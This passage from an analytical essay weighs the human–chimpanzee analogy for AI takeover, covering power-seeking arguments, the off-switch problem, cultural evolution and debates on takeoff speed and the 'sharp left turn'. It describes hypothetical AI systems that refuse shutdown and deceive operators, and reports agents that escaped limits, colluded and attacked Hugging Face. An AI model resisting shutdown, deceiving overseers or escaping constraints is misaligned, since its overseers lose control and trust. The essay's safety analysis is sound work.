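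The behavior of other intelligent animals suggests to Zador and LeCun that seeking dominance is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. Male elephants and male orangutans do fight, but over access to females. Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

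This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence creates a desire to rule. However, it mostly concerns rank within a species, and humans did not gain control over other apes by seeking rank among them. Orangutans in Borneo have lost much of their forest to palm oil plantations, and a planter can clear that forest without any wish to dominate orangutans.

Many defenders of the comparison attribute the risk from AI to indifference rather than malice. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) gives the examples of pigs, which people keep in cramped cages because they like bacon, and the sea mink, a North American relative of the weasel, which hunters wiped out without anyone setting out to exterminate it. Tegmark says that people keep horses because they find them useful or like them, but destroy ants that get in the way. He imagines robots that want to cover California with data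 centres and treat people trying to save their houses as an obstacle.

In an interview broadcast in October 2026, Elon Musk said that chimpanzees cannot command humans and that people will find it similarly hard to make a far smarter AI obey (summarized in Chinese in 快科技, *马斯克发出惊人预言*, 2026). He also said that such an AI might have little interest in ruling people, since humans don't usually go out of their way to interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. The figures for western chimpanzees make this less comforting, because most of the people whose farms, mines and roads replaced the forest had no interest in chimpanzees either.

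The existence proof therefore shows that a species can take control of another's fate while pursuing other ends, even without a will to dominate. It does not show whether AI systems would do the same, since that depends on their goals.

In an interview reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026), Hinton says that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control away from people "because that's the way to get stuff done." He imagines an AI with the task of reducing atmospheric carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that it should get rid of people, while a very intelligent one would realize that whoever gave it the task wanted a better world for people to live in. But an AI could understand what people want without caring about it, and Hinton says that present systems mainly pursue the goals they have, not human well-being.

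The science writer Michael Shermer has argued that an AI would have to be aggressive to do such harm. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a reply that a heat-seeking missile feels no aggression but is still worth worrying about.

Carlsmith makes a general version of Hinton's argument, claiming that suitably intelligent agents that make plans will by default have a reason to gain and keep power, because power helps with almost any objective. A small example shows why some researchers expect this of agents with very different goals. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. In 18 of the 24 possible rankings of these four outcomes, the best outcome requires staying on. So if nothing is known about the robot's goals, it will probably prefer to stay on.

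The weak point is the assumption that nothing else is known. Developers don't choose a robot's goals at random, and training might favour the six rankings in which switching off comes first. Staying on is also far short of taking over the world. The robot example is a simplified version of a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to this and similar results.

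Ngo concedes that human success required both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive." An AI without that drive would have only the first of these. Zador and LeCun could fairly take this as support, though Ngo expects many kinds of training to reinforce the pursuit of goals.

Species can also relate in other ways. *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* describes mutualism, in which each species benefits the other, and argues that what matters is how likely each relation is. Horses and people benefited each other for thousands of years. After cars and tractors replaced horses, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the 1910s to about 3 million in 1960. Mutualism protects the weaker party only while both sides benefit, and people might not stay useful to a machine that can do everything they can.

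### The apes never had a say

The apes give the least support to the prevention claim, because they never tried to stop humans from gaining power. No chimpanzee knew that humans were becoming dangerous, and none could have organized the others to resist. Bostrom also mentions the Neanderthals, who were much closer to modern humans in ability and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. They are a more worrying precedent, but researchers still disagree about how much competition with modern humans, climate and their own small numbers each contributed to their disappearance.

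Hendrycks quotes a more general version of the claim from Hinton, that there is "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Examples are hard to find, apart from the usual one of babies controlling their mothers. But we would expect a poor record if hardly anyone had ever been in a position to try, so it doesn't prove that such control is impossible.

Some people argue that a gap in intelligence is enough by itself to make AI uncontrollable. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, found six chains of reasoning from four speakers in which people cannot control a vastly more intelligent entity because it can predict and exploit them. Fourteen chains from twelve speakers relied on AI systems having goals that conflict with human welfare or survival. The argument from conflicting goals is more complete because it includes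 a motive for acting against people.

The most important difference between the cases is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolutionary process that produced humans, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI and how much power they give it. Carlsmith considers this a more serious problem for the comparison than the example of chimpanzees and mice. Carlsmith's later essay raises the same difficulty for comparisons with an alien landing, because with AI "we get to build the aliens".

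Defenders of the analogy accept that AI developers have some control over what they create, as apes did not with humans, but question how much this helps. Carlsmith replies that some control over the process doesn't guarantee enough control to get the outcome people want, and calls the comparison between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering" on this point. Bensinger and colleagues go further and expect superintelligent systems to end up with the wrong goals if developers use anything like present methods. That claim may be right, but the history of apes can't support it, because apes never tried to choose what goals humans would have.

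Russell, who named the gorilla problem, wants to make use of the difference. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their true objective, which should make them more deferential and easier to control. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it simply acts, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

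If the machine does nothing, the value is 0. But if it lets the user decide, and the user stops it whenever the action would be bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The machine therefore has a reason to let the user control the off switch.

The reasoning works only if the machine cares about what is good for the user and the user can tell good actions from bad ones. A machine that is already certain gains nothing by asking the user. Still, people have the opportunity to try something like this, which gorillas never had.

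According to Ngo, whether people could prevent a takeover depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what the systems are doing, how tightly they constrain them, and how well they cooperate with each other. People have some influence over all of these, whereas apes had none when humans emerged. But recent attempts at constraint have not gone very well. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Ma, the agents were supposed to find out how to exploit a software flaw, and they worked together and deceived the researchers. OpenAI then added safeguards, but in September it disclosed more hacks, some of which had happened after the safeguards were in place.

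## Whether individual intelligence or shared culture gave humans their power

In his gorilla problem, Russell assumes that intelligence gave humans their supremacy. But humans may control the fate of other apes either because each person can out-think an ape or because of cumulative culture, the knowledge and technology that each generation inherits, improves and passes on. If the first explanation is right, humans are evidence that a cleverer mind can gain power, while the second would make them evidence of what a large group can do when it keeps what its members learn.

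### A late rise to power

*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives dates for the spread of people across the world. The table lists them alongside some other landmarks.

| Years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–7 million | The human and chimpanzee lines separate |
| About 300,000 | Some human ancestors have brains of about modern size |
| 50,000–60,000 | People leave Africa and start to spread across the world |
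| 45,000 | People reach Australia |
| 30,000 | People reach the Arctic Ocean |
| About 12,000 | Farming begins |
| 5,000 | People live in almost every habitat on land, and some can write |
| About 250 | Steam engines begin to power industry |

Brains of about modern size have existed for only about 5% of the time since the split, and farming for about 4% of that.

In *Better without AI*, which a participant quotes in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, David Chapman concludes that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. He thinks technologies that gave people much power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and that the gains since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly didn't come from greater innate intelligence. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich similarly note in *The cultural evolution of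 technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of animals without cultural learning; a termite mound, for example, is at least as elaborate as a stone hand axe.

Chapman's "a few thousand years" is probably too short. The people who reached Australia had fire, spears and some kind of boat, and only one other land mammal, a rodent, had made that crossing. Many of Australia's large animals later died out, though researchers disagree about how much hunters contributed. But Chapman's main point holds even with an earlier date. People went from spears to power stations without any known change in the brain on a similar scale, so bigger brains can't be the whole explanation. They could still have been necessary for the growth of culture, even if culture eventually contributed far more.

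### Twice the neurons

Before that, the brain grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. According to *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*, people have about 86 billion neurons, against an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. Elephants have about 251 billion, but only 5.6 billion of these are in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which handles much of perception, planning and reasoning.

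The human lead over other apes is smaller in the cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives about 8 billion cortical neurons for chimpanzees and 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, while *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 16 billion for people. The human figure is uncertain, since three research groups found averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion. People therefore have roughly 1.3 to 2.6 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees.

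According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain follows the scaling rules of other primate brains and is remarkable only for how many neurons it contains. This fits the view that making a mind bigger can give it new abilities. But we can't tell from the number of neurons whether the added ones made people better at solving problems alone or better at learning from each other. To distinguish between these abilities, psychologists have given people and apes the same tests.

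### Toddlers against apes

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Children of that age can talk but are years away from reading and school arithmetic. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead in everything. A special talent for culture should instead have put them ahead mainly in learning from others, communicating and working out what others want.

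Every participant did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours in total. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. In one, for example, participants had to follow a hidden reward as it moved. In the social-learning tasks, an experimenter solved a simple but not obvious problem and then let the participant try. The average scores are below, along with a few individual tasks that differed from them.

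| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding a reward by the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have specialized skills for living in cultural groups, and find no support for the idea that human minds are better at everything.

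Although the average scores were tied, the children did better in the three causal tasks that required a judgement before touching anything, and the chimpanzees did much better in the task that involved using a stick. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That would be a reasoning ability, useful to people working alone as well as to those learning from others.

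A bigger difficulty is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children were toddlers. The comparison shows what people start with, but adults reason far better than toddlers, partly because of what they have learned and partly because their brains have matured. The experiment can't separate those two causes.

The tests may also not be sensitive enough to detect differences in general intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the same tests to 18 macaques and baboons, which did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also performed like great apes on a similar set of tasks. If monkeys, ravens and chimpanzees all get similar scores, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weak evidence that the two are equally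 good at physical reasoning. Insensitive tests are a much less likely explanation for the gap in learning from a demonstration, where toddlers scored 86% and chimpanzees 10%.

### The chimpanzee with the famous memory

Defenders of the cultural account, such as Vinding, often add that chimpanzees are better than people at working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. This claim is based mostly on one young chimpanzee in Kyoto called Ayumu.

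*Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) described a test in which five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. Participants then had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts. The shortest display left no time to look around the screen, yet the chimpanzee Ayumu still got about 79% right. None of the nine university students scored nearly as high. Ayumu's mother, Ai, scored below the students' average.

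Ayumu was the best of the three young chimpanzees in the project and had spent a long time on similar tasks. Each chimpanzee also had ten sessions of the final test, while each student had one. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) let two people practise, and both matched Ayumu's accuracy. The sample is tiny, but it is enough to refute the claim that no adult human can do what Ayumu did.

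Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed the wider evidence in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and estimated that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, give or take one, which is roughly the level of a child of four or five. The traditional figure for adult humans is seven, give or take two. Read and colleagues argue that larger working memory made complex technology and social life possible. If so, individual intelligence accounts for a good part of humans' power.

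Other experiments suggest a narrower gap in working memory. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours* describes one in which chimpanzees searched a set of containers for food and had to remember where they had already looked. Some remembered at least their last four choices, though unlike people they didn't adopt a search strategy that would have made the task easier.

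*Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) examined the idea that only humans are good at remembering the order of events. An experimenter dropped a food reward and a ball of paper towel into an opaque tube, and the food stayed within reach only if the towel went in first. Only one of the 13 chimpanzees learned the task, but it did so after 324 trials, whereas bonobos in earlier experiments had failed to learn arbitrary sequences, such as a blue screen followed by a yellow one, in 2,400 trials. Without the physical link between the order and the result, human children found the task difficult until they were 10 or 11. Reindl and colleagues conclude that some of the apparent gap between humans and other apes comes from artificial tests and from people's experience of similar puzzles.

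Individual adult humans probably reason better than individual chimpanzees. Boyd and colleagues, who argue for the cultural account, accept this for planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but deny that this advantage is enough to explain human success.

### Starving where others hunted

In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans came to dominate the globe through their "collective brains", meaning the ability of groups to connect and learn from one another over generations. On this view, a person alone is nearly helpless. In *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a larger role. He argues that people could use it to devise weapons, traps and the like to overcome the defences of plants and animals, which change only as fast as they can evolve. Pinker's account also includes language and social life,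 so the two disagree mainly about how much people work out for themselves.

Stranded explorers offer a rough test of whether intelligence can replace inherited local knowledge. In 1846 ice trapped Sir John Franklin's two ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Franklin's men had food for three years and a large library, but all of them eventually died, many from starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. They knew that caribou skins taken in autumn make the best winter clothes, and that a bit of down over a seal's breathing hole will stir when the seal comes up. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, he asked the Netsilik to teach him, and his whole crew survived those winters.

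Franklin's men weren't stupid, but their deaths are not a clean test of whether human power comes from individual intelligence or shared culture. Over a hundred sailors needed food in a place where people normally hunted in small groups, and lead from their tinned food may have poisoned them.

A better example from Boyd and colleagues is the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make tools. For about forty years the survivors had no kayaks, no bows and no fishing spears of the kind other Inuit used, although the streams were full of fish. They remembered that these tools existed but couldn't make them. Around 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit, whose brains had not changed in the meantime, adopted them at once, and their falling population began to grow.

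Reasoning can even lead people to abandon practices that protect them. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe by soaking and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* explains that amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over years. A clever cook who kept only the steps that improved the taste could slowly poison the family.

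Individual intelligence still matters, since somebody has to invent the things that others copy. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) had people and simple computer programs make virtual artefacts under different conditions. Human reasoning contributed a lot to the inventions, but groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time.

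### How a small difference can grow

Chimpanzees live in groups too, so the strength of human culture needs explaining. Unlike some human children, chimpanzees that grow up among people do not become engineers. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whose theory *The SocialAI school* summarizes, traces cumulative culture to mental abilities for communicating, understanding others and learning from them. If he is right, the choice between culture and cognition is partly a false one, because the capacity for culture is itself cognitive.

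Attempts to teach apes human inventions show the same thing. In *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023) worked with six chimpanzees that already knew the order of the numerals from 1 to 9, and trained them to continue to 19. One of them, Pal, learned to order two-digit numerals perfectly. The training took nearly four years, and Pal came to the test booth on 498 days. The human participants needed no training because they had learned the numerals as children.

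Chimpanzees learn from each other. Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate* describes 14 chimpanzees that had failed for three months to open a puzzle box, then learned to do it after a trained member of their group showed them how. Edwin van Leeuwen, who led the research, stresses that it is only one study and that humans are much more inclined to learn socially. In the wild, one community cracks nuts with stones, while another nearby did not start doing so even when researchers supplied the nuts and stones, according to Scimex's *Chimpanzees need teachers to learn tool-use*.

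A simple model shows how a modest difference in learning can become a huge difference in knowledge. Suppose that each generation invents *a* new techniques and that a fraction *r* of the existing stock *K* survives into the next generation. The stock then changes according to

K(next) = rK + a,

and it settles at a/(1 − r). With ten inventions per generation, a species that retains half of its techniques ends up with 20. One that retains 90% ends up with 100, and one that retains 99% ends up with 1,000. By contrast, doubling the number of inventions only doubles the final stock. Real cultures are more complicated, since old inventions help people to make new ones and larger populations have more inventors. But even this model lets one species accumulate fifty times as much as another without being any better at solving problems.

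The two accounts therefore partly explain different things. Differences between human and chimpanzee minds, especially in how well they learn from others, help explain why humans built cities and chimpanzees didn't. The reasons humans built cities in the last ten thousand years, and not a hundred thousand years ago, are mainly accumulated culture and conditions such as climate.

### Can the step happen twice?

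Vinding's zero-to-one objection to the ape comparison rests on the cultural account. It concerns two steps, symbolic language and cumulative technology. Symbolic language let people represent and build on complex ideas, including physics good enough to predict the motion of the planets. Better theories may refine those predictions, but nobody can again go from having no physics to having some. Cumulative technology took people from using no energy beyond their food to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. A later species could use more, but that would be a difference of degree. Vinding places most of both steps between early and present-day humans, and so credits culture as much as biology.

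Vinding concludes that people could understand a superhuman AI much better than chimpanzees understand people. Vinding quotes Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish don't understand humans because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, while humans already have sciences of the mind that apply to minds more capable than their own.

Vinding also doubts that human ability occupies a narrow band far below what is possible. In chess, a beginner has a rating of around 300, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and perfect play might rate about 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Vinding admits that chess is only one limited game. Even that close to perfection, the best human would lose nearly every game against a perfect player, because a deficit of 700 points means an expected score of less than 2%.

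The zero in "zero to one" is open to question because chimpanzees have some culture. *Culture is critical in driving orangutan diet development past individual potentials* also presents evidence that wild orangutans learn more about food from others than one animal could discover alone. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* reports that researchers who complain of a double standard against ape culture still regard humans as by far the most cultural primates. The human advantage may therefore have been a very large difference of degree, and such differences can occur again.

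There could also be other steps that humans haven't taken. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* suggests that the next divide might be the ability to live indefinitely and copy oneself. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train and can't be copied, whereas a trained AI model can be copied in minutes. Another participant answers that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, so AI's only advantage is speed. But speed might be enough. Someone who was awake for only one day a month would soon lose track of events, even if they were as intelligent as everyone else.

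### One machine or many

AI systems don't have to repeat the early stages of human culture. Language models learn from an enormous collection of human writing, so they start with much of what people took thousands of years to work out. They also depend on that writing. One participant in the same discussion doubts that a language model built in 1950 could have done much, even with modern computers and code, because there was no internet to learn from. Written culture also has gaps. A system that has read about a skill may not be able to perform it, just as the Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was but couldn't build one.

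If individual intelligence gave humans their power, the ape comparison is evidence about what a kind of mind can do, and it gives some support to the fear that a single, very intelligent system could gain control. The support is limited because no lone human ever gained control over apes. Chimpanzees are dangerous to an unarmed person, and an armed person relies on a weapon that other people invented and made.

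If shared culture gave humans their power, the human case shows how powerful a population that keeps what it learns can become. It would not be a precedent for a single system that overpowers everyone by reasoning alone. An AI system without access to other minds, records or tools would be in much the same position as Franklin's crew, however clever it was. With an internet connection, it would be more like Amundsen, a capable newcomer who could learn from the locals.

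On the cultural account, a large population of AI systems resembles humanity more closely. In the simple model of accumulation, systems that store and share their discoveries could bring *r* close to 1 if they can find and use what they have stored. Adding systems would also raise *a*, the number of inventions, though perhaps less than proportionally. Derex and Boyd found that groups produced the most complex innovations when they were large and only partly connected. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, likewise trace human culture to hunter-gatherers who moved often between camps. A million copies of one model that share the same information may keep producing the same ideas, so they might be less inventive than a million different people.

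If both accounts are partly right, humans show that a moderate improvement in the ability to learn from others can eventually give a species great power. The same would apply to a single AI system to the extent that it can draw on human culture, and to a population of AI systems to the extent that they can also build on each other's work. Humans accumulated knowledge slowly, partly because every child has to learn it from the beginning, whereas a copy of an AI model starts with everything the original learned in training.

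## The rise of humans as a precedent for sudden gains in AI

People have walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees cannot make fire. The biological difference behind this looks modest, since the human brain is largely an enlarged version of other primates' brains. Some writers conclude that a modest change to an AI system could likewise bring an enormous gain in ability.

The human lineage shows that ability can grow far out of proportion to changes in the brain. The further claim is that the same can happen in AI, within months rather than millions of years. People who debate this call the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI the *takeoff*. If it is abrupt, developers may have little chance to learn from systems that are dangerous but still manageable.

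### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gave the best-known reply in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff, but still a weak one. Chimpanzees are bad at technology, he argued, because natural selection favoured those that survived and bred in forests, not those with technological skill. The precedent would be alarming if selection had favoured that skill in chimpanzees for millions of years without success, and a species with a brain three times larger had then reached the Moon.

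Christiano thinks evolution changes a species gradually on the measure it is optimizing, while other traits can change very fast. For example, someone who has trained as a runner for years and then buys a bicycle will get better at cycling very quickly, although their fitness has not jumped. Human technology may have been a similar side effect of evolution, because natural selection cannot look ahead to what will help distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation.

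Unlike evolution, AI developers select for useful ability all the time. They would make the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee as useful as they could, so it would be very different from a chimpanzee. Christiano therefore expects that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as much effect on the world.

Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, meaning that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It is slow only relative to a fast takeoff, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year output takes 23 years to double. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

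### Two replies to Christiano

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo divides Christiano's reply into two premises. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, so steady selection for culture would have produced steady progress. The second is that people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs.

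On the first premise, Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture and gives a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Explanation | Probability | Bearing on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use until a species has other abilities | 40% | Favours a jump |
| Culture would have been useful, but selection on individuals missed it | 45% | Favours Christiano |
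| Cultural skills are complex and hard to evolve without other skills | 15% | Favours a jump |

Simple arithmetic supports the first explanation. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill lasts about ten generations on average, and at 95% it lasts about twenty. A small gain in accuracy therefore makes culture much more useful, whatever selection favoured before.

The second premise is doubtful because researchers overlook things too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, much of the field dismissed neural networks for years. An idea that researchers neglect while computers get a thousand times faster may have a much bigger effect when somebody tries it. Developers may also be unable to train directly for what they want, and may instead train for whatever is easy to measure and hope other skills follow, which would be uncomfortably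 similar to what happened with humans.

Ngo gave the two premises probabilities of 50% and 30%. If they are independent, the chance that both hold is 15%, yet Ngo moved only slightly towards a fast takeoff, partly from doubt that the argument addressed the right questions. One reader thought the second premise required too much of developers. The reader took Christiano's point to be about what a process selects for, not how clever it is, so even clumsy developers should make fairly steady progress in usefulness if they always select for it.

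Yudkowsky is more hostile to the essay in the comments that open a 2021 transcript of his discussion with Christiano. He grants that progress towards general ability should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it. But he thinks the human case shows something about minds that is true regardless of what selection favoured. Natural selection works by adding a fairly small number of genes, and brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power plants. He concludes that there must be places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side."

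He also denies that having most of the technology brings a proportionate share of the results. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "tech" but less than 10% of humans' impact on the environment. His other example is that no ape can drive a car with only ten times as many accidents as a person.

Yudkowsky is right that the human case proves such places exist. It doesn't prove that AI developers will reach one in a single step, and AI has not developed the way humans did. As he says himself, gradient descent can cover many fields by learning large numbers of shallow patterns, without the depth of a human or even a chimpanzee. AI systems have since been useful at many stages short of full human ability, which is closer to what Christiano expected. Several generations of models have done part of a programmer's job, for example, while no ape can do even a tenth of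 it.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added a claim about goals. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some team will eventually train an AI that generalizes far beyond its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. It would not need training in its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon without being selected for rocket engineering. He calls this transition the *sharp left turn*. He expects the AI's good behaviour to fail at the same time, much as humans did not come to desire genetic fitness once they could understand it.

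Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let designated characters remove them from the game, and answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system takes the left turn. In new situations, it still avoids fooling itself, but it is no longer willing to be shut down and may start deceiving its operators.

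His reason is that training tends to pull a system towards general competence but not towards the goals its makers want. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and making effective plans, and he compares the resulting pull towards competence to sliding into a well. There is no similar well for goals, and a competent system can pursue almost any of them. Competence also gives a system reasons to work around restrictions that conflict with its goals.

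The sharp left turn does not require an AI to redesign itself. Soares points out that humans outstripped other animals without understanding or controlling their own brains.

Soares predicts both that AI's abilities will jump and that its good behaviour will not survive. Either could happen without the other, since good behaviour could survive a jump or wear away during gradual progress. The human leap bears directly only on the prediction about abilities. Soares also concedes that sceptics may not be persuaded until it is too late, since people already have most of the advance evidence he expects. An AI that answers moral questions well would not reassure him, because OpenMind's systems did that too.

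### Learning that died with the learner

Pope accepts that something like a sharp left turn happened to humans, but attributes it to a peculiar waste in evolution that AI training does not share. The mechanism has four steps:

1. In most species, what animals learn dies with them, and only changes in the genes carry over.
2. Learning within a lifetime is much faster than selection. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each generational step of selection.
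3. Humans began to pass on part of what they learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.
4. Progress therefore accelerated enormously, although brains themselves had been improving smoothly.

The figure of 100,000 depends on treating one update in a brain as equal to one step of selection across a whole species. Pope thinks this assumption is conservative, because brains probably learn more from each update. The two processes are so different that the number can only be illustrative, but the gap would still be large if the number were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

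Developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computation into one large training run, rather than training millions of small models, discarding everything the models learned and then adjusting the design slightly. New models often start from scratch, but each uses far more computation than the last. If each run uses five times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together come to 1/5 + 1/25 + 1/125 + …, or a quarter of the new one, so even perfect reuse would save little computation.

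Researchers have tried training with an inner learning process inside an outer one. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner process than on the outer one. Later researchers removed nearly all of the inner computation and got about the same performance. Pope infers that building AI with a billionfold imbalance like evolution's would be foolish, even for someone who cared only about capability.

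Pope uses an imaginary car company, EVO-Inc., to show how little we can learn from a badly understood precedent. Its cars sometimes explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. Other manufacturers still have to worry about fuel tanks exploding, but EVO-Inc.'s record doesn't help them assess that risk.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in other ways, if AIs contribute to AI research or gather new training data for themselves. He expects both to be less abrupt than the human leap and to leave room for experiments along the way. He also expects alignment methods to keep working through many improvements in capability. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers should still work, with some adjustment, after engineers find a more efficient way to train the underlying model. This is a reasonable expectation for ordinary improvements,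 but Soares worries about a change large enough to give the model new ways of thinking, which Pope's examples don't cover.

### Did animals already pass learning on?

In 2023 Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, disputed the first step. Animals have many ways of passing things on without genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers send hormonal signals to their offspring, and beavers leave dams behind. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another monkey do the same, which suggests a good deal of brain capacity for imitation. If passing on more learning would have brought such huge benefits, and animals already had the means to do it, it is strange that they went so long without doing so.

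Kulveit suggests that something else may have changed first. Culture may have become a second evolutionary process, in which ideas competed and spread from brain to brain, eventually leading to the use of fire, symbolic language and the division of labour. Or one small piece of knowledge may have made everything after it possible. In that case, animals could have had plenty of capacity to learn from each other but lacked the right thing to pass on. If so, sudden jumps would be more likely in AI as well.

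One reader objected that most of these channels transmit very little information. A dam does not show an animal how to build one, and imitation shows how to do something but not why it works. Pope could therefore revise the first step to say that other animals lose most of what they learn and cannot keep improving on the rest. The chimpanzees that copied each other's solution to a puzzle box fit this version.

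The revision changes the argument, because a steady improvement in transmission can produce a late, steep rise without the removal of any single obstacle. In the simple model from the previous section, a species that goes from retaining none of its techniques to retaining half only doubles its stock, whereas going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Pope's conclusion requires that people understand what caused the human leap and know that AI lacks it. Kulveit seems right that they don't understand it well enough, but this uncertainty also weakens the argument that the leap is evidence for a jump in AI. Kulveit shares Pope's doubts about strong conclusions of that kind.

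### Learning without an answer key

In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argued that Pope had explained only how ideas get passed on. Lasting progress needs a source of new ideas, a way of selecting the good ones, and the ability to keep building on those that survive. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody has given them new data or bigger brains.

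AI systems can do something similar where an automatic check exists. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, could use the rules of the game to determine who had won. Proof-checking software can confirm that a formal proof is correct. But people developed mathematics without such software, and they have also made progress in fields where no automatic check exists. Byrnes attributes this progress to discernment, the sense that an idea is coherent, which improves with practice.

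Byrnes claimed that the publicly available models of early 2025 did not combine all three ingredients to any significant degree. They could detect a mistake within a conversation, but could not revise their permanent knowledge as a person does. He therefore expected the real left turn to come later, when AI acquires open-ended learning of its own. He did not expect it to happen overnight, and thought it might take a couple of years. He compared it to the last 100,000 years, in which people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains.

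Evidence from late 2026 partly fits this. AI systems have produced major new proofs, such as one on matrix multiplication, in a field where software can check the reasoning. They do less well on tasks where a person has to judge the result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so gains there may just come later.

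### Measured progress

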